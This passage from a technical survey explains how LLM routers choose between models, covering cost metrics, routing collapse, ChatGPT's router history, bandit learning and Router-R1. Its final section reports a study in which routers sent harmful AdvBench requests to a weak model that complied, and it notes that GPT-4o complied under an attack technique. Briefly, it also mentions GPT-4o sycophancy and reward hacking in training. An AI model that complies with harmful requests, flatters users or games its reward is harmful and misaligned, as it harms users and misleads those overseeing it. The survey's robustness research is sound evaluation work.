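Routing by source depends heavily on which questions the builder used for training. If the training set's mathematics questions are mostly hard, the router learns to send all mathematics to the strong model, even easy requests such as splitting a restaurant bill. Some of SeLMRoute's gain from using question categories may not carry over to real users, whose questions do not come from a fixed set of tests.

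### Metrics that reward escalating hard questions

To avoid rewarding these habits, Wang and colleagues propose three changes to how researchers evaluate routers.

The first divides the test questions into a hard band, which at least half of the models fail, and an easy band. The hard band held 26.2% of the questions in the reported data. A router scores well if it escalates many hard questions and answers easy ones correctly while spending little on them. Its accuracy and spending on hard questions do not affect its score.

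The second change bases the penalty for each answer on the average cost of the model that wrote it, regardless of the answer's length. This removes the incentive to escalate questions that have short answers. The third change applies to routers that predict difficulty. It checks whether they rank questions correctly within each source, so recognizing the source doesn't improve their score.

The first change depends on a value judgment. When no model can solve a question, the standard score is the same whichever model attempts it, so the cheapest is the better choice. Wang and colleagues assume that users would still want the strong model to try, and would ask it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. They did not test this assumption on users, and they treat the change as optional for readers who disagree.

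Two good reasons support the assumption. A strong model's failed attempt may still contain a useful partial solution, which a right-or-wrong label does not record. The researchers also sampled only one answer per model, so some questions that every model failed may be solvable on a second try.

But a user may not want to pay for an expensive wrong answer, and a wrong answer from a strong model can be more convincing, as Garg and Sagtani showed with medical questions. Hard questions also draw on the same budget as other questions. In the Rasch example, escalating a question with d = 4 instead of one with d = 1 yields 0.36 fewer expected correct answers.

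Wang and colleagues built their own router to show that these behaviors are avoidable. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized language model, reads the question, and a small network predicts its difficulty from the model's internal activity. Questions above a chosen threshold go to Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The router's choices followed difficulty, but it was no more accurate than random mixing. On categories it had not seen in training, it scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower. Even a router with perfect knowledge of difficulty gained nothing measurable, because the two models were so close in accuracy.

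When its training covered the same categories as the test, their router escalated more hard questions than random mixing did at the same easy-band cost. On unfamiliar categories, this advantage was mostly within the margin of error. Ten times as much training data did not help it rank unfamiliar questions within a source, so a question's wording may not reveal much about its difficulty.

The choice of metric has a much larger effect when the weak model is gpt-oss-20b. At $40 per 1,000 questions, a router given perfect information about difficulty scored 6.4 points below random mixing on overall accuracy, because it spent its budget on long questions that Opus 5 often failed too. On the revised metrics, the same router beat random mixing at most budgets. An operator who adopts the revised metrics may therefore give up some correct answers overall so that users with the hardest questions get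 the strong model.

### A router that also chooses the answer's length

Charging average costs makes sense only if the router can't control how long an answer will be. Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *R2-ROUTER*, built a router that can. It picks a model and a token limit together, then adds an instruction such as "use at most 200 tokens" to the request. For a request x, it chooses the model m and limit b with the largest value of

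(1 − λ) × predicted quality(x, m, b) − λ × cost(m, b).

In the first section's example, the strong model costs 2 cents and has a predicted quality of 0.90. When λ is 0.10, it scores 0.70 and loses to the weak model, which scores 0.78. If the strong model could give a shorter answer for 0.4 cents with a quality of 0.86, that option would score 0.82 and beat both. A router that assumes one fixed answer length per model leaves this option out of its comparison.

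R2-Router was trained on answers from 15 models to about 31,000 questions at 16 length settings, from 10 tokens to an ordinary answer of up to 4,000. A judge graded the answers. R2-Router matched the quality of earlier routers at a fifth to a quarter of their cost. Asking the models to be concise did not help the earlier routers catch up, because those routers still treated large models as too expensive and routed questions away from them.

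Xue and colleagues also prove that the best choice over models and lengths is at least as good as the best choice over models alone, as long as the original lengths remain available. The same is true whenever options are added, provided the router chooses by their real quality. In practice it chooses by predicted quality, and 240 combinations of model and length give it more chances to overrate one. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. The router also led on RouterArena, which scores answers against a key, so its advantage doesn't depend on the judge.

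Large models usually kept to the token limits. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 stayed within about 10% of the limit in more than 97% of answers when it was 100 tokens or more. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did so in only 3% to 21% of answers when the limit was 10 tokens. This has little effect on savings because small models are already cheap.

The quality label matters even more when a router controls length. The researchers note that if a question needs a detailed answer, short answers will get low scores and the router will allow more tokens, but this works only if detail raises the score. With an answer key, a bare "42" scores the same as a full derivation, so a router trained on exam results would learn to leave out explanations that a student might need. A judge biased toward long answers would have the opposite effect.

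### Routing collapse

Difficulty blindness and length reversal come from the cost penalty, but the overpaying described in the first section appears when cost hardly matters. *When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, 2026), an early version of *When LLM Routers Overpay*, calls this overpaying routing collapse. (The collapse in Garg and Sagtani's study was in the opposite direction, toward the cheapest model.) In Lai and Ye's setup, the user sets a maximum cost per request, and the router picks the model with the highest predicted quality within that limit.

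Near-ties are part of the cause. On RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models, the two best affordable models did equally well on 94.9% of requests when the cost limit was high. In a tie, the router should pick the cheaper model. But it compares predicted scores, which are almost never exactly equal, so the tie-breaking rule rarely applies. If the router predicts 0.86 for an expensive model and 0.81 for a cheap one, it picks the expensive one, even when both would answer correctly. Such small prediction errors hardly affect the training loss, but they change which model answers.

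Lai and Ye found that routers also collapsed on the questions they had trained on, so the collapse does not require unfamiliar questions. When they added random noise to the true scores, choices shifted toward the strongest model as the noise increased.

Random errors alone do not explain why the strong model usually wins, however, since they should favor the cheap model just as often. The paper's revised version tested this with symmetric errors, and the more expensive of two equally good models won about 50% of the time. Adding a small bonus for generally stronger models raised the figure to between 68% and 79%, while assigning the bonuses at random returned it to about 50%. When two models are nearly tied, small differences can decide the choice, and the models' average scores favor the expensive one.

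The size of this bias depends on how the router is trained. A router trained to predict scores by regression favored the expensive model in 97.6% of comparisons where a cheaper one was equally good, compared with 53% for a router trained to name the best model.

Some apparent overpayment is reasonable given what a router can know. Suppose the strong model is right 95% of the time on some kind of request and the weak model 85%. Both are right on most of these requests, so an oracle that knows the results in advance would usually choose the weak model because it costs less. The router has to choose before seeing any answers, and the strong model is more likely to be right. If the router's objective is to get the best quality within a spending limit, spending below the limit carries no penalty, so it should choose the strong model every time.

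The label also affects how common ties are. RouterBench mostly marks answers right or wrong, and a cheaper model was good enough on 94.7% of its requests by the revised version's count. On MixInstruct, which scores answers on a continuous scale, the figure was only 0.5% when scores had to match exactly, but 44.4% when differences of up to 0.02 counted as ties. An operator therefore has to decide how much worse an answer can be before the difference matters.

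### Repairs for near-ties

The simplest fix is to keep some cost penalty at every budget. In the example where the predictions are 0.86 and 0.81 and the prices differ by 1.8 cents, any λ above about 0.028 would make the router choose the cheap model. But the router would then also choose the cheap model when the strong one really is 5 points better.

Lai and Ye propose a router called EquiRouter that learns to rank the models instead of predicting their scores. For every pair of models in which i should rank above j, training minimizes

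log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))),

where s is the score the router gives each model. Model i ranks higher if its answer was better, or if the two answers were equally good and i was cheaper. The preference for cheaper models is therefore part of training and no longer depends on exact ties between predictions.

On RouterBench, EquiRouter matched GPT-4's accuracy at 77% of GPT-4's cost, while the best earlier router needed 94%. When EquiRouter was trained with ordinary score prediction instead of the ranking loss, it needed 96%, so most of the saving comes from training it to rank models rather than predict their scores.

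The paper also introduced a Routing Collapse Index. A request scores 1 if the router's choice falls short of the best available quality. Otherwise, its score is the share of cheaper models that would have done as well. If the router picks a correct but expensive model and six of the ten cheaper models would also have been correct, the request scores 0.6. EquiRouter averaged 0.69 and earlier routers between 0.76 and 0.79, so most of the measured problem remained. The index also combines overspending with the opposite error, because a router that sends a hard question to a weak model and gets it wrong scores 1.

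*Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains a router to name the best model for each question. When several models are right, ordinary labels name an arbitrary one. The researchers instead group similar questions and divide the label among the correct models, with larger shares for those that do better across the group. This helps the router ignore lucky guesses, but the labels don't include cost, so ties go to the generally stronger model, whereas EquiRouter's training gives them to the cheaper one. The researchers use "routing collapse" to mean poor performance on new questions, so their results don't show whether the method reduces overpayment.

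### Rankings that depend on the cost weight

The cost weight determines which mistakes matter, so it can also determine which router scores best. Suppose router A has an accuracy of 0.80 at a cost of 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, and router B has an accuracy of 0.70 at a cost of 0.10. If the score is (1 − β) × accuracy − β × cost, where β is the cost weight, A scores higher when β is below 0.2 and B scores higher when it is above 0.2.

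Feng and colleagues compared routers at five cost weights, from β = 0 to β = 0.8, and found large reversals in their rankings. On general language tasks, RouterDC came first when only quality counted (β = 0) and tenth of eleven at β = 0.8. On visual tasks, a simple neural network called MLPRouter ranked near the bottom at β = 0 but first from β = 0.4 upward.

Some of these changes in rank reflect very small differences. RouterDC's lead at β = 0 was 80.56 to 80.54, and the visual tasks had only 188 test questions. Still, a router's rank means little unless the cost weight is close to the one the operator will use. Price was also a poor guide to quality in this pool. Always using the largest model scored an average of 38.7 across the text, memory, visual and time-series tasks, compared with 37.9 for always using the smallest.

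A change in prices can have the same effect as a change in the cost weight. *MeterRouter* (2026) describes a router that assigns models to a team of AI agents. When its developers set the price of gpt-oss-120b to a tenth of normal, the router gave that model to the first agent on 92% of questions. It did so on 23% of questions at the normal price and on none at ten times the normal price.

The router's accuracy fell from 75.0% at the lowest price to 68.2% at the normal price. If it had kept its low-price choices, each question would have cost at most about 0.09 cents at normal prices, against a budget of 5 cents. The router therefore lost nearly 7 points of accuracy to save less than a tenth of a cent per question. Few operators would knowingly make that trade, so it helps to convert a router's savings into money saved per correct answer lost.

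### Pricing a wrong answer

A single score for quality and cost also can't distinguish a choice that was expensive but safe from one that was cheap but wrong, as Moslem and Kelleher point out. Suppose the score drops by λ = 0.05 for each cent spent, and the strong model costs 1.8 cents more. Escalating a request that both models would answer equally well lowers the score by 0.09. Sending a request to the weak model when it is 18 percentage points less likely to be right also lowers the score by 0.09, because the saving offsets half of the lost quality. The first mistake wastes less than two cents, while the second could give someone a wrong answer about a tax deadline.

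Elbakoury and colleagues suggest a training loss that treats the two mistakes differently:

loss = cost + γ × max(0, minimum quality − predicted quality).

Using an unnecessarily strong model adds only its price. Falling below the minimum quality adds a penalty, and γ sets its size per unit of missing quality.

The penalty enforces the quality minimum only if γ is large enough. In their example, the minimum is 0.950. The strong model scores 0.950 at a cost of $0.015, and the weak model scores 0.949 at $0.0006. With γ at 2, the weak model's loss is $0.0026, still below the strong model's $0.015, so the router picks the weak model. It would pick the strong model only if γ exceeded 14.4, which means valuing a full unit of quality at more than $14.40. Where the minimum must be met, they recommend making it a fixed requirement instead of a penalty.

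They also warn against setting the minimum quality as a percentage of the strong model's. If the strong model is right 99% of the time, a target of "95% of its quality" permits an accuracy of 94.05%, so the error rate can rise almost sixfold, from 1% to 5.95%.

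## Routers that learn from user behavior and by reinforcement learning

Most routers learn from a fixed table of graded answers. A router inside a popular product can instead keep learning from how people react to its choices. Reinforcement learning can also avoid the need for such a table by having the router try out choices during training and rewarding it based on the result. In both cases, someone has to decide which outcomes count as good.

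### The three signals behind ChatGPT's router

The best-known router that learned from its users is ChatGPT's. OpenAI launched it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, to choose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The choice affected accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where the reasoning model was right 55% of the time and the fast model 46%, both without web access.

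OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the models, describes the router's training in a single sentence. OpenAI trained the router continuously on real signals, including users' switches between models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness.

A switch usually means the user wanted something other than what they got. Someone who reads a quick answer about a clause in their lease and then asks the reasoning model the same question was probably disappointed by the quick answer. But people also switch because they are curious or tired of waiting, and those who don't notice an error have no reason to switch. At launch, only paying users had a menu for choosing models, so most of these signals probably came from them. Switches were also hard to interpret when users didn't know which model had answered. By mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*,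 the fast option could pass a request to the reasoning model without always showing that it had done so.

Preference rates can cover any request, including ones with no correct answer, but they share the weaknesses of Arena votes. User approval had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic a few months earlier. OpenAI has not explained how it collects the preferences, and the method matters because someone who rates an answer after a two-minute wait is probably more likely to consider the delay than someone who compares two finished answers side by side.

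Measured correctness is the only one of the three that directly penalizes a pleasing wrong answer, but it requires a way to check answers. OpenAI doesn't say how it measured correctness for the router. In separate tests on requests typical of ChatGPT, it had a language model with web access look for factual errors. People who checked the same claims agreed with this grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

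OpenAI has not published the weights of the three signals, and they could decide which model answers. Suppose that on some kind of medical question the signals look like this:

| Signal (invented figures) | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| User doesn't switch away | 97% | 95% |
| User prefers the response | 55% | 45% |
| Response is correct | 80% | 92% |

If the target is a weighted sum with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the fast model scores 0.768 and the reasoning model 0.744, so the router picks the fast model. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the scores are 0.784 and 0.832, so it picks the reasoning model. Both sets of weights would fit OpenAI's description, which includes neither cost nor waiting time but isn't presented as a complete list of signals.

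### From launch to rollback

GPT-5 replaced ChatGPT's menu of models with what OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* call "a single auto-switching system". Users soon complained. Fortune (2025) reported that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them, and that the company said it had fixed faults in the routing. On August 12, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and brought GPT-4o back for all paying users.

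The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that many people also suspected the router was sending expensive requests to cheap models to save money. Because they didn't know what the router was trained to optimize, they couldn't tell deliberate savings from mistakes.

But the new system sent many more people to reasoning models, the expensive kind, than the old menu had, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On August 10 he wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted the post on his blog, remarked on how few people had used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o.

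The figures count people, not messages, so they don't show what share of requests the router sent to a reasoning model. They also don't isolate the router's effect among Plus subscribers, who could select a reasoning model themselves and had a new one to try. Free users couldn't select one at launch, so the router probably accounts for most of their increase.

In November 2025 OpenAI let its fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, decide when to reason before responding, while the Auto setting continued to route between models, according to an OpenAI document that Willison (2025) quotes. OpenAI had said when it launched GPT-5 that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one.

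On December 11, four months after the launch, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. GPT-5.2 Instant became their default, and they had to select reasoning from a menu to use it. OpenAI's stated reason in the release notes was "to maximize choice". This explains little, because users could apparently already select reasoning by hand, and the change only removed the automatic option.

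WIRED reported a different reason, as summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. An unnamed source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question and people disliked waiting. OpenAI told WIRED that, based on user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. The Decoder adds that reasoning models are expensive to run, and Gizmodo presented the whole change as cost-cutting.

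These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each one mattered. The claim about daily use rests on one anonymous source, but OpenAI's later decisions support the claim that users disliked waiting. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it observed that "users prefer faster responses". It shortened one of them again in February after further testing. These settings applied to people who had chosen a reasoning model, so even they apparently disliked long waits.

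If WIRED's source is right, OpenAI judged the router by its effect on the number of daily users, which was not among the router's disclosed training signals. If someone waits two minutes for a correct answer about a tax form and then doesn't open ChatGPT for a week, the answer counts as a success on measured correctness, but the number of daily users falls. A router trained on daily use might have learned to avoid the reasoning model on such questions, even when that model was more accurate. Removing the router had much the same effect for free users. The router may still have been choosing well, since people may have disliked waiting even when the reasoning model gave the better answer.

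### How ChatGPT selects models now

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved it from the main menu to a settings panel. On September 14 OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety purposes. The original router had treated phrases like "think harder" as a reason to use the reasoning model, but OpenAI says they no longer change the thinking level on these plans.

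So for most users, a learned router no longer decides whether a question needs more thought. The table shows the arrangement in late 2026, based on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and, for organizations, *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

| Plan | How a request gets more thinking |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | The user presses a "Think" button, which uses the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna |
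| Plus and Pro | The user picks a thinking level; ChatGPT can still switch by itself for safety |
| Business | The user picks a level, or leaves on a setting that adds reasoning automatically |
| Enterprise and Edu | The user picks a level, except in workspaces set up for specialized medical routing |

Some switching still follows fixed rules. For example, subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6 with medium thinking.

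Manual choice lets users avoid waits they don't want, but it relies on them to recognize when a question needs more thought, and Altman's figures suggest that few did under the old menu. Someone who doesn't realize that a question about mixing two medicines is difficult has no reason to press "Think".

### Routing signs of distress

OpenAI also used the router for safety for a time. In September 2025 it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different model. It said reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

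Some users who had chosen GPT-4o objected when other models began to answer them. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system worked message by message and that each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. The system's target differed from user preference, since it overrode the user's choice of model.

On October 3 OpenAI began routing distressed users who had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, which could help them sooner than the reasoning model. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant with help from more than 170 mental health experts and judged that it now handled distress as well as the reasoning model did. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses falling short of the desired behavior by 65% to 80%.

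The Decoder lists the loss of this automatic handling as one effect of the December rollback, and reports OpenAI's reply that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. The practical loss was probably smaller than it sounds, because these conversations had already been going to the fast model for two months. Still, free users lost a separate check that could send a message to another model. Their safety now depended more on the default model recognizing distress by itself, and the evidence that it could came from OpenAI's own tests.

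### Seeing only the chosen model's result

A router that learns from live use gets feedback only on the model it chose. If it sends a request to the fast model, it gets no feedback on what the reasoning model would have said. Benchmark routers avoid this problem because researchers have every model answer every question to build the training table. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) prepared the data for its comparison routers this way, with several answers from each model.

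Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") but sees only the payouts of the machines he plays. Some routers, such as C2MAB-V from 2024, use bandit methods to choose models.

Such a router can confirm its own early mistake. In an invented example, models A and B cost the same, but A satisfies 80% of users on tax questions and B satisfies 70%. The router tries each model on five tax questions and from then on always picks the one with the better record. A satisfies only three of its five users, and the chance of a result that bad or worse is about 26%. B satisfies four, so the router picks B even though A is better.

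| Tax questions answered | A's record | B's record | Router's next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | B |
| 110 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 74 of 105 (70%) | B |
| 1,010 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 704 of 1,005 (70%) | B |

B's record falls to its true level of 70% but stays above 60%, so however much traffic the router handles, A never gets another tax question and its record never improves. The router gives up 10 satisfied users in every 100. The mistake would not show up in the router's logs, because its forecast for B is now accurate and no new evidence contradicts its forecast for A.

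The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing a model that doesn't look best in order to learn about it. If the router sends a random 5% of the next 1,000 tax questions to A, about 40 of those 50 users will be satisfied. A's record becomes 43 of 55, or 78%, and the router switches to it. If the router then keeps exploring by sending 50 of every 1,000 questions to B, about five more users will be dissatisfied than if it sent them all to A.

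A less wasteful method explores mainly where the router knows little. It adds a bonus to each model's record that shrinks as the number of trials, n, grows:

score = observed success rate + c / √n.

With c set to 0.5, after 110 questions A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75, so the router tries A again. As A's successes accumulate, the router comes to choose it because of its record rather than its bonus.

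### Correcting for the router's past choices

A router can rank models wrongly even with plenty of data on each, because earlier routing choices determined which questions each model received. Suppose the weak model is right on 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and the strong model on 98% and 70%. An earlier router sent 90% of easy questions to the weak model and 90% of hard ones to the strong model. Out of 100 easy and 100 hard questions, the weak model gets 85 of its 100 right and the strong model about 73 of its 100. A new router trained only on these totals would choose the weak model, although the strong one is better on both kinds of question.

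If the old router recorded the probability of each choice it made, the builder can correct for this by dividing each result by that probability. The weak model's 81 correct easy answers count as 81 / 0.9 = 90, and its 4 correct hard answers as 4 / 0.1 = 40. That makes 130 out of 200, or 65%, which is the accuracy the weak model would have had if it had answered everything. The same calculation gives the strong model 84%.

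The correction works only if every model had some chance of receiving every kind of question. If the old router never sent hard questions to the weak model, there are no results to reweight. Rare choices also make the estimate noisy. In the example, each hard question that the weak model answered counts ten times, so a few lucky guesses could shift its score a lot.

User behavior fills some of these gaps, though unevenly. When someone switches models and repeats a question, the operator sees how both models handled it. But users mostly do this when the first answer disappoints them, so the operator rarely learns whether the reasoning model would have improved on a quick answer that the user accepted. Showing some users two answers side by side would give a fairer comparison, but the operator would have to generate both. OpenAI has not said how its router explored alternatives or corrected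 for its own choices.

Frequent model updates make the problem worse. ChatGPT moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025. Each time, what the router had learned about the old models applied less reliably to the new ones, and it had to learn partly from scratch.

### Router-R1's loop of reasoning and calling models

Reinforcement learning lets a router explore before it has any users. The router acts, a program scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Exploring this way wastes computing time but doesn't give any user a worse answer.

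Jiaxuan You, one of Router-R1's developers, told Fortune that he believed GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it. Router-R1 is designed to split queries this way. The router is a language model with 3 billion parameters, built on either Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.2. It can call six larger models, from Mistral 7B to Mixtral 8x22B, and its instructions include a short description of each.

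Suppose a user asks which of two films has the older director. Router-R1 first writes out its reasoning about what information it needs. It then names a model and writes a question for it, such as who directed the first film and when that person was born. A program sends this question to the named model and inserts the reply into Router-R1's text. The router reasons again, may query another model about the second film, and writes the final answer. It can make up to four such calls, or none if its reasoning produces an answer without them.

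Training scores the whole sequence with

reward = format + (1 − α) × outcome + α × cost reward.

The format term is −1 if the router's output breaks the required layout and 0 otherwise. The outcome term is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The cost reward ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when the router calls more expensive models or when those models write more tokens. The weight α sets the balance between correctness and cost. A separate penalty limits how far training moves the router from its initial language model.

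The developers ranked the terms to prevent reward hacking, collecting reward without doing the task. If the format is wrong, the other two terms count as zero, so a router can't earn the cost reward with cheap but malformed output. When they left out the format term, training became less stable and the router often produced meaningless text.

Despite the ranking, a wrong answer can earn a higher total reward than a correct one. Suppose α is 0.6, a correct answer from a large model has a cost reward of 0.2, and a wrong answer from a small model has a cost reward of 0.9. The correct answer earns 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52, and the wrong one earns 0.54. In general, the wrong answer earns more whenever its cost reward is higher by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 when α is 0.6 but only 0.11 when α is 0.9.

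Zhang and colleagues tested values of α from 0.6 to 0.9. Accuracy declined gradually as α rose, and the router learned to call small models first and larger ones only when necessary. This strategy resembles a cascade, but it emerged from training on the reward and was not programmed.

### What Router-R1's results show

The main experiments measure accuracy with α set to zero, which gives the router no incentive to save money. The developers trained Router-R1 on 14,000 questions from two question-answering datasets and tested it on those two and five others. The table shows the average share of answers that exactly match the answer key. In the comparison methods that call other models, the same small model read those models' replies and wrote the final answer.

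| Method | Qwen2.5 as the small model | Llama 3.2 as the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.135 | 0.150 |
| Small model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine (Search-R1) | 0.291 | 0.311 |
| Best trained one-shot router (RouterDC) | 0.314 | 0.324 |
| Always ask the largest model | 0.338 | 0.350 |
| Untrained small model picks one model for the whole question | 0.329 | 0.346 |
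| Untrained small model splits the question into sub-queries | 0.288 | 0.184 |
| Router-R1 | 0.416 | 0.409 |

Router-R1 beat always asking the largest model by 6 to 8 percentage points, while none of the trained one-shot routers beat that baseline. Splitting a question into parts without training lowered accuracy by 4 points with Qwen2.5 and 16 with Llama 3.2, so the gain depended on learning how to split questions and use the replies.

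It is less clear how much of the gain came from choosing the right models. Reinforcement learning also taught Router-R1 to write answers in the form rewarded by exact-match scoring, which may reject "Paris, France" if the answer key has "Paris". The comparisons lack a useful control, in which the same small model is trained the same way but can call only the largest model. Search-R1 comes closest, and its lower score suggests that training for exact matches doesn't explain the whole gain, but it consulted a search engine instead of other language models.

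Router-R1 called other models more often on questions that required several facts than on those that required one. The commercial routers that Wang and colleagues tested mostly lacked this kind of sensitivity to difficulty. But the number of facts a question requires is often clear from its wording, while the difficulty of a single step may not be.

The developers also added two unfamiliar models to the pool without retraining the router, giving it only their descriptions. Average accuracy on four datasets rose from 0.458 to 0.463. Adding the models therefore didn't reduce average accuracy, but the gain is too small to show that the router used them well. Because the router relies on descriptions, it might also send too many requests to a model whose description overstates its abilities.

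The router explored mainly at the start of training. Its instructions encouraged it to try different models, but its choices became less varied as its rewards rose, and training settled within 100 steps. If its assessment of a model was still wrong by then, it would have had few chances to correct it, like the router that stopped choosing model A.

### Writing sub-queries instead of choosing a label

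A one-shot router makes one decision, and its worst mistake is to pick the wrong model. Even R2-Router, which also sets a token limit, passes on the user's request essentially unchanged. Router-R1 can fail in more ways. It may leave a condition out of a sub-query, so that even a capable model's correct reply doesn't answer what the user asked. It may also misinterpret a correct reply, because a model with 3 billion parameters writes the final answer even when one many times larger supplied the facts.

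Assigning credit to individual choices is also harder. A one-shot router receives a score for the one model it picked, while Router-R1 receives one outcome score for a sequence of up to four calls. If the first model gives a wrong birth date and the second corrects it, the final answer is right and the reward doesn't distinguish the useful call from the useless one. The router has to learn the difference from many such sequences. A router more closely resembles an optimizer when a single reward shapes a longer sequence of its decisions.

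Unlike a one-shot router, Router-R1 can combine facts from different models, check a doubtful reply with another model, and stop when it has enough information. *MeterRouter*, which assigns models to a team of agents, also spreads one task over several models, but it lost accuracy for tiny savings, which suggests that a badly set cost weight can undo the benefit.

Router-R1's cost reward counts only the tokens that the called models write, not the router's own reasoning, so training doesn't discourage the router from reasoning at length. The reward also omits waiting time, although each call has to finish before the router can read the reply and decide what to do next. Developers of a chat product would probably have to add a term for waiting time, since slow answers reportedly drove users away from ChatGPT's router.

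## How routers handle harmful and high-stakes requests

Most routers' training objectives have no term for safety. Two models with the same predicted quality and cost get the same score, even if one would refuse to help plan a burglary and the other would help.

Safety affects a router's choice of model only where the quality label happens to reflect it. Labels based on answer keys come mostly from exams, which contain few requests that a model should refuse. In a preference vote, the person judging a refusal is usually the one who made the request, and may prefer the model that complied. People in a crisis may also prefer an answer that agrees with their bleak outlook to one that urges them to call someone. Even a label that rewards good refusals has little effect if requests that call for refusal are rare in the training data, because training usually counts every error equally.

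### Harmful prompts in the DSC benchmark

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested where routers send harmful and high-stakes requests. Their DSC ("diverse, simple and categorized") benchmark has 3,087 prompts, covering code, mathematics, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions, private information and harmful requests. Many of the code, mathematics and translation prompts are deliberately easy. The weak model answers them as well as the strong one, so sending them to the strong model gains nothing.

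The harmful requests are 50 prompts from AdvBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse such requests. Three of the five routers were Ong and colleagues' designs, trained on Arena votes and judge labels: matrix factorization, BERT, and a causal language model (Llama 3 8B). These three chose between GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral 7B as the weak one. The other two were commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, one choosing between two Llama 3 models and the other between two Claude models. The table shows the share of prompts that each router sent to its strong model.

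| Router | Harmful prompts | Simple arithmetic | Simple code | Easy LeetCode problems | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 4% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 20% |
| BERT | 8% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| Causal language model | 48% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 55% |
| Random mixing | 50% | 50% | 57% | 51% | 55% |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 69.3% | 70% | 32% | 24% | 75% |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 10% | 64% | 30% | 7% | 70% |

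Mistral 7B complied with every harmful prompt, according to a judge, while GPT-4o refused all of them in their plain form. A user would therefore have received harmful help on 96% of the plain prompts with the matrix factorization router, 92% with BERT and 52% with the causal model, compared with 50% if prompts had been routed at random. GPT-4o did comply with 60% of the prompts under the most effective attack technique the researchers tried.

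Although the sample has only 50 prompts, the matrix factorization router sent two to GPT-4o and the BERT router sent four, both too far below 50% to be chance. The causal model router sent 24, which is indistinguishable from random mixing. The Llama router's 69.3% must have a different basis, because 69.3% of 50 is not a whole number.

The results for the Bedrock routers are also harder to interpret, because Kassem and colleagues didn't report how often those routers' models complied with harmful requests. If the cheaper Claude model refuses them, sending it 90% of them is ideal, because its refusals are as good as a more expensive model's.

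### Why harmful prompts went to the weak model

The three vote-trained routers sent nearly all the simple code and arithmetic to GPT-4o, although the weak model would have done as well. Matrix factorization sent most writing tasks to the weak model. The other two routers' results on writing were close to random mixing, and there were only about 20 writing questions. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers choose a model by a request's category instead of its difficulty, much as some commercial routers choose by a question's source. AdvBench prompts are mostly short instructions to write or explain something, so a router that chooses by category may treat them as routine writing.

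The researchers also suspected that the training data contributed to the problem. Of the 48 harmful prompts that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled training prompts. But according to the paper, most training examples in this category were labeled for the strong model, which should have taught the router to send such prompts there, so the cause remains unclear.

An operator can't solve this by adjusting the threshold. At the default setting, the router escalated simple arithmetic but almost none of the harmful prompts. A threshold low enough to send the harmful prompts to GPT-4o would also send it almost all the arithmetic, and most of the savings would disappear.

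The 200 prompts containing private information showed no worrying pattern. Both models received a similar share, with slightly more going to GPT-4o.

No one appears to have repeated the harmful-prompt test with current models. The outcome depends heavily on which models are in the pool, since the same routing would do little damage if the weak model reliably refused harmful requests.

### A safety term in the score

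A stronger model isn't always safer. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) compared 12 open-weight models on ordinary requests, where a good answer is correct and useful, and on security requests, where a good answer refuses to do harm or resists malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first on security but ninth on usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth on usefulness and ninth on security.

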